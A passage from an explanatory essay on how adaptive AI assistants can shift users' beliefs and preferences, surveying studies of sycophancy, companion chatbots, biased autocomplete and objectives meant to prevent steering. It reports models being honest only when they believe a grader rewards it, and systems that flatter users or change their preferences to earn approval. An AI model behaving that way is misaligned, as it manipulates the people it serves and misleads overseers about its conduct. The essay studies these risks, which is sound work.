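The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so good behaviour in a test may depend on what a model believes the test rewards. The released o3 did have safety training. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

Whether training rewards an assistant for changing what Ruth wants depends largely on who or what grades it. If the grader is a program that checks code, a model that follows it may ignore her wishes but gains no reward by changing them. If her own ratings are the reward, the same tendency would make the assistant attentive to what she likes, but would also give it a reason to do anything that makes her rate more generously. Højmark and colleagues used automated graders and tasks that mostly involved code, so it is still unclear whether models that follow their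 graders also try to change human ones.

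## What has been measured among people who use adaptive systems?

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a real case of human ratings changing an assistant. OpenAI says it first gave the new model to a small group of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between paired replies and how they used it. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests specifically measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

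The ratings were one of several changes. Others affected memory and brought in fresher data, and each had looked like an improvement on its own. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It doesn't compare the assistant with a version trained without the ratings, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from them. OpenAI describes how users changed the assistant but doesn't report whether the assistant changed them.

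OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should reduce replies that people like at first and regret later, but the longer horizon could also reward a system for changing what satisfies them, as it did with Bob.

### How agreement affects people's judgement

Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how it affects people. They first measured how common it was, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Eleven leading models still endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time on average.

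Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, who got either agreeing or disapproving replies about a conflict. In two, people imagined being in a conflict from the forum and read one reply. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight turns. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how ratings after agreeing replies differed from those after disapproving ones.

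| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone also varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, stated source also varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The assistant's agreement changed what people believed about their own conduct and what they intended to do about it. The effects were smallest in the live chat, the setting closest to ordinary use, where people felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends.

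Even that difference may come partly from the disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because they found that people often read neutral replies as agreement. The live-chat figure would look much the same if an agreeing model raised people's confidence by half a point and a disapproving one lowered it by half a point. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply made a significant difference to their judgements.

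People also rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat, they were 13% more willing to return to the model for similar advice. A developer who trains on ratings given straight after a reply is therefore likely to get more agreement, as OpenAI apparently did. But the researchers in these experiments had fixed in advance whether the models would agree, so the models persuaded people without learning from their reactions. The measurements also ended with the session, so we don't know whether people still felt in the right a week later, or whether they apologised.

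### Liking and wanting over a month

Immediate ratings may also be a poor guide to what people will like later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the model, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activity. Engineers call such a pattern a steering vector because it steers the model, not the user. Each person used only one version throughout the study.

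In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and liked the cold ones more than they had at first. A developer who relied on first impressions would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warm versions a month later.

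People came to enjoy the warm versions less, but their attachment didn't decline. When each week's conversations ended, they reported sadness averaging 6 points higher than users of the cold versions did, and this sadness grew over the month. By the end, they also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek companionship from an AI in the future, after adjustment for their answers at the start. The effect was largest for a moderately warm version, which Kirk and colleagues estimated was the closest to the average current model.

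This is fairly good evidence that an AI system can change a preference, because the warm versions were assigned at random. But people only stated an intention. Kirk and colleagues also gave them a choice at the end to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did, with no significant difference between the warm and cold versions. The last questions came in the final session, so the trial can't show whether the wish for AI companionship outlasted the daily conversations.

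About 23% of people came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependence. For every 23 people who had a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, roughly one more showed this pattern. The evidence for that difference is borderline. Their p-value was 0.025, but they tested only for an increase. Testing for a change in either direction would have given about 0.05, the usual threshold.

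Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. After a month, people who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who debated UK policy.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, also found mostly small effects. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to one of three kinds of topic. The clearest effect was on how long people used it, which averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.35 with text.

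At equal amounts of use, people with the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower than text users on a five-point scale of emotional dependence. But the voice affected how long people talked, so the people compared at equal use may differ in other ways, despite random assignment.

Heavier users ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting levels. This much-discussed finding is the weakest in the trial. People chose how much to use ChatGPT, so loneliness may have caused heavy use as well as resulted from it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the questions the researchers registered in advance, which were about voice and topic rather than amount of use. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but everyone used a chatbot, so the fall could have had another cause, such as the season.

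*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a control group that played word games instead of using a chatbot. Over three weeks, the chatbot made no significant difference to loneliness, social health or relationships. Chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with other people than the control group did, averaging 1.95 against 1.46 after one week and 1.94 against 1.49 after two. If that result holds up, people can want an AI's company without wanting less contact with other people.

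### Does it matter whether the assistant remembers?

Half of the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial had a model with memory. Software summarised each conversation and added the summaries to the model's instructions from the second day on. For everyone else, the model started each conversation afresh. Memory, like warmth, was randomly assigned, so the effects of the two can be compared.

| Outcome | Effect of a warm version instead of a cold one | Effect of memory |
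|---|---|---|
| How engaging people found the model (0–100) | +7.4 | not significant |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool (0–100) | +14.5 | +3.0 |
| How conscious AI seems (0–100) | +11.0 | +4.5 |
| Emotional and social health | not significant | not significant |

When Kirk and colleagues asked people whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, the average answer was 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. Memory had little other effect, perhaps partly because people can mistake warmth for memory. Even people whose model remembered nothing thought the warm versions knew them better.

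None of these outcomes shows whether memory makes an assistant agree with its user more. OpenAI says it has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly. If Ruth's assistant has noted that she dislikes criticism, that note could lead it to flatter her, but this mechanism is a guess.

There is better evidence that warmth and agreement go together. In Kirk and colleagues' tests before the trial, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest. Both settings were 1.5 times as strong as the most extreme ones participants used. People with warm versions therefore probably got more agreement as well, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth and agreement.

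### Learning a machine's bias

Kirk and colleagues chose how warm each model would be, but in another series of experiments the machine's influence came from a small error people had made. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained to predict their answers said "more sad" about 65% of the time.

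The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When a network can't predict someone's answer for a particular set of faces, it will be right most often by giving the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot also trained a network on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad". It labelled every set "more sad" and was right 53% of the time. When the answers were accurate apart from a 3% bias, the network's bias was also 3%.

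Fifty new people then judged 300 sets of faces, and saw the first network's answer to each set after giving their own. They had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time beforehand, and did so 50.7% of the time in the first of six blocks with the network and 61.4% in the last. Because they answered before seeing the network's answer, they had learned its bias and weren't just copying it. Another 50 people, who saw answers from humans instead, did not become significantly more biased.

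The size of the machine's bias and people's respect for machines both seem to have mattered. People who thought the network was a person reached 55.3% in the last block, and people who saw human answers but thought they came from an AI reached 54.6%.

The experiment changed people's perception of the faces, or at least their beliefs about them, but not what they wanted. Glickman and Sharot call the process a feedback loop, but they went through the loop only once and never retrained the network on the second group's answers, so we can't tell whether the bias would settle or keep growing. In the theory of performative prediction, that depends on how strongly people respond to each new model.

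Glickman and Sharot asked people to estimate what share of moving dots were going right, and programmed the algorithms in the task by hand. One algorithm overestimated the share by 25 percentage points. Over 30 rounds, people's own estimates went from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high. In a longer follow-up they were 5 points too high, which is still only a fifth of the algorithm's bias. Another algorithm, which was always correct, reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The two algorithms influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

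When Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. After seeing some of these pictures for a second and a half at a time, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38.2% of choices, up from 32.4% before. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. Glickman and Sharot say further research is needed to establish how long any of these biases last.

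### Suggestions that arrive while people write

Ruth uses her assistant for writing, so experiments on autocomplete are closer to her situation. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about public issues. Some received suggestions that the researchers had biased towards one side. If someone began a paragraph about the death penalty with "In my view", the software might suggest an argument for making it illegal.

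Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that in a survey after the task, people who had received suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's side on a five-point scale than people who had written alone. This was true even of people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce its influence, and the information in the suggestions didn't fully explain that influence.

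In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from ideas suggested by an opinionated assistant. This may explain how people can judge each suggestion sensibly and still end up with a one-sided set of thoughts. The study doesn't strictly establish causation, and its findings apply mainly to opinionated assistants.

Suggestions change behaviour as well as opinions. The record of *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* also includes the abstract of an experiment with 118 people in India and the United States. Suggestions from a Western-centric model led the Indian participants to write in a more Western style. The model's tendencies are enough to produce this effect, even if nobody intends it.

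The placement of AI text on a page can also affect readers' attitudes, which matters for search engines and social media feeds because they determine what people see first. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to the summary's stance than those who saw none. A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than one in the middle, but placement made no such difference to intentions or policy support.

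Unlike the mock pages, a real feed also learns from how people respond to its ranking. *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, discusses the work of anthropologist Nick Seaver, who calls recommendation algorithms "active participants" in the making of taste. He may be right, but this is an interpretation of how feeds work, not a measurement of how much they change people.

The autocomplete tool responded to each person's text as they typed, but the researchers had fixed the opinion it promoted, and that didn't change with the suggestions people accepted or ignored. The shift in attitudes is therefore evidence of persuasion. Because the survey came straight after the task, it can't show whether the shift lasted.

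### What remains after the machine has gone

Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had a single session with the model and answered more questions about a month later. By then, the model's warmth made no significant difference to whether people intended to seek AI companionship or believed that AI is really conscious. In the trial with a month of daily use, people with warm versions scored 4.9 points higher on that belief than people with cold ones. Repeated use seems to matter, although Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the two trials. They also didn't ask about either outcome right after the single session, so we can't tell whether an effect faded or never existed.

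The most direct evidence that changes in behavior persist comes from people who were trying to teach a machine. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. According to Communications of the ACM, people who thought their choices would help train an AI were more likely to refuse unfair splits, even though this cost them money. They kept doing so later, when no AI was involved.

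These people picked up a habit while trying to influence the AI's training (the outer loop). Their behaviour changed because of what they believed about that training, not because of anything the AI did, so the AI didn't steer them. Still, the result suggests that a few sessions of adapting to a learning system can change how people behave after the system is gone. It doesn't show whether they had come to care more about fairness or had just got used to refusing.

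Some changes may have spread beyond individual users. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed 740,000 hours of recorded speech from before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that people had started to use words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve", more often. The study covers far more people than any of the trials, but the researchers did not assign speakers to use a chatbot, and the speakers could have picked up the words from each other.

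### The missing variable is speed

None of these studies varied how fast a system adapts. Kirk and colleagues came closest, comparing a model that updated its notes after each daily session with one that kept no notes. The differences were small, as one would expect if adapting quickly isn't enough to steer people. But this is weak evidence, because the researchers hadn't trained the model to use its notes to influence anyone, and one can infer little about an assistant that updates after every message from a comparison between daily notes and none.

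In most of these experiments, the machine learned more slowly than the people using it. The face-judging network, the sycophantic models and the biased autocomplete tool kept the same rule throughout, while people adjusted to them within minutes. The systems influenced people by being consistently biased in one direction. The researchers usually chose that direction, but in a commercial product the outer loop would partly determine it, based on how earlier users had responded.

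The trials with chatbots and writing tools show that a system following a fixed rule can change people's beliefs and stated wishes, usually by a modest amount. The case that learning speed matters still depends on theory and on the cursor and forearm experiments, in which researchers varied the speed but told people what to aim for.

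## How could an adaptive assistant be designed not to steer?

Slowing down an assistant that adapts too quickly could protect its users, depending on which of its two loops the developer slows.

### Speed limits

Slowing the inner loop would often hurt the user. In the bar game, people could do much better against a machine that copied them immediately than against one that never moved. Slow reactions are also harder to learn from. Ruth has the best chance of learning how the inner loop reacts, and using that knowledge, if it reacts immediately and in the same way every time.

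Each update from the outer loop makes some of what Ruth has learned out of date. Less frequent updates give her time to learn each version, but they also let the developer see how people behave after adapting. The machine in the third bar experiment found its best rule this way, so slowing its outer loop further wouldn't have protected anyone.

A developer could also limit the size of each update. In the earlier example of Ruth's taste for pleasantries, full refits every 13 weeks took her taste from one line to 1.85 after a year and 1.98 after two. If each refit could change the drafts by at most 0.1 lines, her taste would reach 1.63 after a year and 1.83 after two, but it would still end at 2. The limit gives more time for someone to notice the drift, though in the meantime Ruth gets fewer pleasantries than she has come to want. Slower updates can also leave her further from where she began.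 In the example with two stable message lengths, she ended at eight lines when the assistant refitted every three weeks and at two lines when it refitted every two weeks.

The outer loop therefore also needs a rule about what it may learn from. If the developer chooses between versions by how much people use them after six months, waiting that long makes it easier to select for steering. If the developer chooses by something Ruth's tastes can't affect, such as whether the dates in her messages are right, changing her tastes doesn't help a version get chosen.

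Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting changes in the person instead of changes in the model. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences we would expect her to have at time t with the system and those we would expect under some baseline. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, for a tutoring program, a human tutor. A system is acceptable only if

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step, and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B.

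Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the size of the gap at any moment. If δ_max were half a line, an assistant could move Ruth's taste by half a line overnight and still comply. A real speed limit would cap the difference between Δ(t + 1) and Δ(t). The second condition counts a gap again at every step it lasts, so a lasting change counts for more than a brief one. To check either condition, the developer would need a good estimate of what Ruth would have wanted otherwise.

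### Whose judgement should count?

A developer could also change the assistant's objective. Carroll and colleagues, in the paper that introduced Dynamic Reward MDPs, compare eight objectives for a system whose user's preferences may change. Most of them differ in which version of the user scores the system's actions.

| Objective | Who scores each step | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at that step | Influence that costs approval now and earns more later |
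| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Any influence that leaves her approving of what happened |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Holding her to her first preferences, or changing her if that serves them |
| Natural-shift reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Influence that this version of her would approve of |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person as she is at that step | Only policies that leave the course of her preferences unchanged |
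| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, ignoring all later steps | Influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that the designer picks | Whatever that version would approve of |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that the system could bring about | Only policies that no version scores below inaction |

Final reward, which scores a system by the preferences the user ends up with, leaves the system freest to steer. Consider Bob, the user whom a recommender could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Even over a single step, showing him conspiracy theories scores 100, because his changed preferences determine the score, while doing nothing scores 10. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to the standard way of training language models on human ratings. People judge a reply after reading it, so a reply can earn approval by changing the reader's mind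 or by hiding its faults.

Initial reward, which scores the system by the preferences the user had when training started, looks safer because the system can't raise its score by changing those preferences. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the best policy keeps him one, and would convert him back if something else changed his mind. Asking him for his preferences again from time to time might not help, since he would repeat the same ones.

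An assistant that optimizes initial reward, meaning the preferences a person starts with, may still change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek most wants to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. The best policy under his initial preferences is to talk him into becoming a poet and keep encouraging him, however unhappy he gets.

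Natural-shift reward avoids some of this lock-in. Suppose again that Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist. Without the recommender, he would return to his old self after one step, so the objective scores every step after the first by his old self's preferences. The best policy shows him conspiracy theories once and then stops. This objective doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition without an assistant. It also doesn't reward a teacher for helping a student acquire a taste that the student would never have acquired alone.

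Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Every version of the person scores each possible policy, or whole course of action, and the designer rules out any that some version scores below inaction. From the rest, the designer picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other is better for one version without being worse for another. Correcting Ruth's spelling would probably pass. Bob's original self scores each showing of a conspiracy theory 110 points lower than doing nothing, so only inaction passes.

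Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real use. Carroll and colleagues accept that it may be too restrictive, but say that if no action passes, that may be a reason to ask whether to build the system at all. Another problem is that ParetoUD gives a veto to every version of a person that the system could bring about, including versions that would not otherwise exist.

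### Taking the person's preferences out of the incentive

Those objectives still have to specify whose approval counts. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the system's incentive to change "delicate" parts of its surroundings, such as a person's political beliefs. They call something delicate if it is hard to write a suitable reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence.

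An action can raise the reward directly or by changing something delicate, such as a user's taste. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that don't pass through the delicate part. To score an action, the designer works out how the delicate part would have developed under some default action and calculates the reward as if it had developed that way. Ruth's assistant would then be rewarded for how well a draft suited the taste she would have had by default, so it would gain no reward by making her easier to please.

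In a small test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. It responds to changes in the delicate part of its surroundings, here the person's position, but has no incentive to cause them.

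The difficulty is estimating what would have happened by default. The most principled method is to simulate a default policy that the designer trusts. A cruder method uses a rule for how people's preferences usually develop, and the crudest assumes that preferences stay as they are now. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't reveal the effect that the objective depends on, so the designer has to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

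Farquhar and colleagues tested all three methods in the simulated news service of Krueger and colleagues. Each method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. The researchers left loyalty out of the delicate part because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. Loyalty changed about as much as it did without the methods.

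Preferences still drifted, because in this simulation even random recommendations change them. Accurate recommendations change them faster because they show a user the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning side effects are unlikely to harm it. They know of no general way to prove this stability. Plain retraining doubled Ruth's taste for pleasantries, so that taste wasn't stable.

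A penalty on changing users' preferences can also cover changes that are side effects. The penalty that Carroll and colleagues tried in 2022 required knowing those preferences, so they also tested whether a developer could estimate them from records of what users had seen and chosen. They trained a model on 7,500 of these records, each covering ten choices, and then trained recommenders on users simulated by the model.

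On the original simulated users, the penalised recommender scored a total of 15.52 across engagement and the two checks against other preferences, and the unpenalised one scored 3.36. The model ranked the two correctly but estimated the unpenalised recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice its true value. A developer who relied on such a model would choose the better recommender but underestimate the harm the worse one does.

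The method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and it needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as the baseline, to approximate having no recommender. The equivalent for a writing assistant is less clear, since nobody would want random drafts.

### Assistants that expect their users to learn

Many methods for learning what people want assume that people already know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how to help someone who is still finding out. In a multi-armed bandit, a player repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards she doesn't know, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the assistive version, she requests an option, and a robot chooses either that option or a different one. She then sees the robot's choice and the reward it produced. The robot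 sees only her requests, not the rewards.

Suppose an assistant always picks the option its user has asked for most often. This corrects occasional slips if she knows what she likes, but if she is still learning, it can keep her from finding out which option is better. Say Ruth tries two document formats, and the better one happens to go badly the first time. She asks for the other, the assistant makes it the default, and she never gets the experience that would have changed her mind. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot that follows this rule can leave a learner stuck with the worse option forever.

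They then trained robots to help five kinds of simulated learner in games with four options and 50 rounds, where each choice earned either 0 or 1. One learner usually asked for the option that had done best so far, but sometimes asked for one at random. Compared with no help, a robot that took her learning into account raised her total reward by 2.13, while one that assumed she already knew the best option lowered it by 3.95. That assumption left four of the five learners worse off.

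In a variant where the robot could act before the person did, the trained robots first tried the options evenly so that she could learn what each was like, then let her choose while they watched, and finally repeated the option she seemed to prefer. This changes what she does, but her own rewards set the direction of the change. How easy she is to help also depends on how much her requests reveal. A learner who repeats an option after a success and switches after a failure does badly alone, but each of her requests shows whether the last choice succeeded. With a robot's help, her regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner working alone.

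All the learners were simulated, and robots trained to help one kind of learner sometimes harmed another kind. The model also assumes that each option has a fixed value for the person to discover. If trying a format can give Ruth a taste for it, an assistant that explores on her behalf partly decides what she will find she likes.

### Informing a person now or teaching her for later

An assistant that expects its user to learn sometimes has to choose between helping her today and making her better at the task. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, analyse this choice for a doctor who predicts patients' risk from test results, with an algorithm deciding which tests she uses. Each test has a true weight a in the prediction, and the doctor believes that its weight is h. With results on a standard scale, using a test reduces her average squared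 error by

a² − (a − h)².

The first term measures how informative the test is, and the second measures the harm from misreading it. A very informative test can make her predictions worse if she misreads it badly enough.

In one example, a doctor can use only one of two tests per patient. She thinks the more informative test points in the wrong direction.

| Test used | True weight | Doctor's belief | Error at first | Error once she has learned |
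|---|---|---|---|---|
| More informative | 1 | −0.5 | 2.41 | 0.16 |
| Less informative | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

If the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once, the more informative test gives a lower total error from the third patient onwards. Noti and colleagues weight each patient δ times as much as the one before. For this fast learner, teaching is better when δ is above about 0.6. If she closes only a tenth of the gap in her belief each time, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.89. If δ is instead read as the chance that the collaboration continues after each patient, teaching is better when the expected number of patients is above about two and a half for the fast learner, or nine for the slow one.

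Noti and colleagues prove that at least one optimal plan uses the same tests throughout, so the algorithm never needs to start with easy tests and move on to harder ones. They also prove that more patience and faster human learning both favour informative tests. A slow learner is therefore more likely to get an assistant that works around her misconceptions rather than correcting them.

A longer horizon gave Bob's recommender an incentive to convert him, but it gives this algorithm an incentive to teach the doctor, because the algorithm is evaluated on her error. That error depends on patients' actual health, so the algorithm can't change which predictions are correct by changing her beliefs. If it were evaluated on her satisfaction instead, it could succeed by instilling any belief that made her content.

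The analysis has no human participants, and its main results assume that the algorithm knows the true weights, the doctor's starting beliefs and how fast she learns. Noti and colleagues also ask whether choosing a less informative test because the doctor understands it amounts to manipulating her. They find no formal difference between this choice and ordinary simplification, but they think people would mind more if it led to costly or invasive tests.

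### Finding the user's optimum by watching her

The designs so far need an estimate of what the user wants, believes or would have become. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, describe a machine that needs only to see what she does. The person and the machine each control an action, h and m, and the cost depends on both. Only the person can see the cost. The machine starts with a guess (ĥ, m̂) at the pair of actions that is best for her, and improves it in rounds:

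1. In one trial, the machine holds its action at m̂ and records where the person settles.
2. In another, it moves with her, setting m = (h − ĥ) + m̂, and records where its own action ends up.
3. Her position in the first trial becomes the new ĥ, and the machine's position in the second becomes the new m̂.

The cost function was (h² + m²)/2, where h is the user's action and m is the machine's, so it is lowest when both are 0. Suppose the machine first guesses that the best actions are ĥ = 0.2 and m̂ = 0.6. If it holds its action at 0.6, the user's best action is h = 0. If it moves with her, keeping m = h + 0.4, her best action is −0.2, which brings m to 0.2. The machine takes h from the first case and m from the second, so its new guess is (0, 0.2). The next guess is (0, 0.1), and the remaining error halves every round.

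When the machine moves with her, she can push it, and the direction of her push shows which way she wants it to go. The guess stops changing only when she can't gain by moving alone or by moving the machine with her. Because the cost function is bowl-shaped, that happens only at her optimum.

Isa and colleagues tested this with 80 people in a game where the person and the machine each controlled one number. Each person played ten rounds of two 10-second trials, trying to keep a circle small. The machine started from one of eight wrong guesses, all equally far from the optimum, with ten people assigned to each. Its guesses quickly converged to the optimum from all eight, closely matching the simulations. They also converged in three larger games, with 20 people each, in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers. Participants first had to show that they could find the best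 action, and those who failed five attempts left the experiment, so the results describe only people who could do this.

The machine in the third bar experiment also compared two ways of reacting, but it moved towards whichever gave it the better score. This machine has no score of its own to improve. The design assumes that the machine shares the person's goal, so the developer of a commercial assistant must be willing to give up any aim of its own that conflicts with the user's.

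The experimenters also told people what to aim for, so the optimum stayed fixed while the machine searched for it. Ruth's optimum might move, because the search could take long enough for her tastes to shift. If she needed three weeks to settle after each change, the 20 trials of the simplest game would take more than a year. The number of trials also grows quickly as each side controls more numbers. A round takes two trials when each side controls one number and five when each controls two. By the same pattern, it would take 101 if each controlled ten.

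### Which changes are legitimate?

An assistant that finds what Ruth now considers best is not enough if she wants to change. Its designers then need to distinguish changes she would welcome from changes someone has imposed on her. Ammann's *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* bases this distinction on how the change happens. On this view, a change in someone's values is illegitimate if she could not direct it and correct its course, or if something seriously impeded her ability to do so. For example, an assistant might get better at predicting someone's meals by narrowing her tastes until she always asks for a burger and fries. Even if nobody intended this, she had no real part in the change, and her tastes are poorer than before.

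Ammann sees a general pressure on people to become more predictable, because firms profit from predictability. In a comment below the essay, a co-author of the 2022 paper on preference shifts disagrees, noting that clickbait can get a click now and make a person less predictable later. The commenter argues that the problem would remain even if firms were completely benevolent, since nobody knows how to specify which changes are legitimate. Ammann replies that the pressure comes from prediction combined with the economic setting in which firms use it.

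The commenter suggests natural shifts as a test, judging the system by the preferences a person would have had without it. This test and Ammann's can give opposite results. If a poetry course gives a student a love of poetry she would never have found alone, that love doesn't count in the course's favor under the natural-shift test. Ammann's test would allow the change if the student could question it and turn back. If someone is becoming addicted, and the assistant played no part in it, the natural-shift test still judges the assistant by the addicted preferences, although the person may have had little control over them. Kanwal and Tran likewise say that a baseline of no intervention is not enough in cases such as addiction.

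Another approach is to ask people how they want to change. Ruth has a meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences, if she would like to care less about what her colleagues think of her style. Carroll and colleagues note that their formalism can express such wishes only indirectly, and suggest letting a person score the change from one set of preferences to another. Kanwal and Tran take the term "meta-preferences" from a 2022 paper by Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, and use it for five limits on what a system may do to a person. Besides keeping its influence bounded, the system should avoid setting the person's short-term wants against their deeper values or adding to factual errors that shape what they want. The person should be able to endorse the result when they look back, and the system should keep their options open when it is unclear what they want.

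The test of looking back has the same weakness as final reward, because the assistant has helped shape the person who judges it. It could pass the test by changing Ruth until she approved, so the other four limits would have to prevent that. Meta-preferences can change too. Ruth may want to keep her own voice at first, then gradually stop minding its loss.

She could write down at the start which changes she wants, such as better grammar but not longer messages, and review the list every few months. The first version would record wishes the assistant had no part in shaping. But it could cover only the changes she had thought of, and she might never have thought about sign-offs.

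## How can steering be detected and limited from outside?

The designs in the previous section only help if the developer adopts them. Outsiders can still measure how much an assistant changes people, even though they can't choose its objective. Users and lawmakers can also limit some of the ways it changes people.

### Measuring a firm's power over its users

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure a firm's influence by how much its users would change if the firm acted differently. Let z(u) be some fact about user u as things stand, such as how long she likes her messages to be, and let z_f(u) be what it would be if the firm took action f. The firm's performative power is

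P = max over f in F of the average over users of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where F is the set of actions open to the firm and dist is the size of a change. The investigator chooses the fact, the actions and the measure of distance, so the same firm can have a lot of power over one thing and none over another.

In the taste example, Ruth eventually comes to prefer 1 + 0.5θ lines of pleasantries when the assistant writes θ lines. Suppose all users are like her, the assistant writes one line, and her taste has settled at 1.5. If the developer could choose any number of lines from zero to four, choosing four would change her taste the most, eventually moving it to 3. The developer's performative power over long-run taste is therefore 1.5 lines. Measured after a week, it would be only 0.15 lines, because her taste moves a tenth of the way each week.

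Since P is a maximum, the measured effect of any single action is a lower bound on P. An investigator doesn't need to know what the firm is trying to achieve or who its competitors are.

Low performative power limits what a firm could gain by steering its users, though high power doesn't show that it is steering them. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model trained on existing data has a loss at most 4LP higher than the best model that accounts for how users respond to it, where P is the firm's performative power and L is how quickly the loss changes as the data change. If P is small, a developer has little reason to study how its users respond.

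In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) tested the idea on real web searches. The European Commission had fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the researchers wanted to know how much the order of results affects what people click. They built a browser extension, Powermeter, that randomly rearranged some search pages before the user saw them. Over five months, 85 people produced about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google.

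When the extension swapped the top two results, the click rate of Google's original first result fell from 43% to 24%. Swapping that result with the third lowered its click rate by 27 percentage points. On pages where shopping boxes normally appear, a one-place drop combined with ads and shopping boxes reduced the first result's clicks by 66%.

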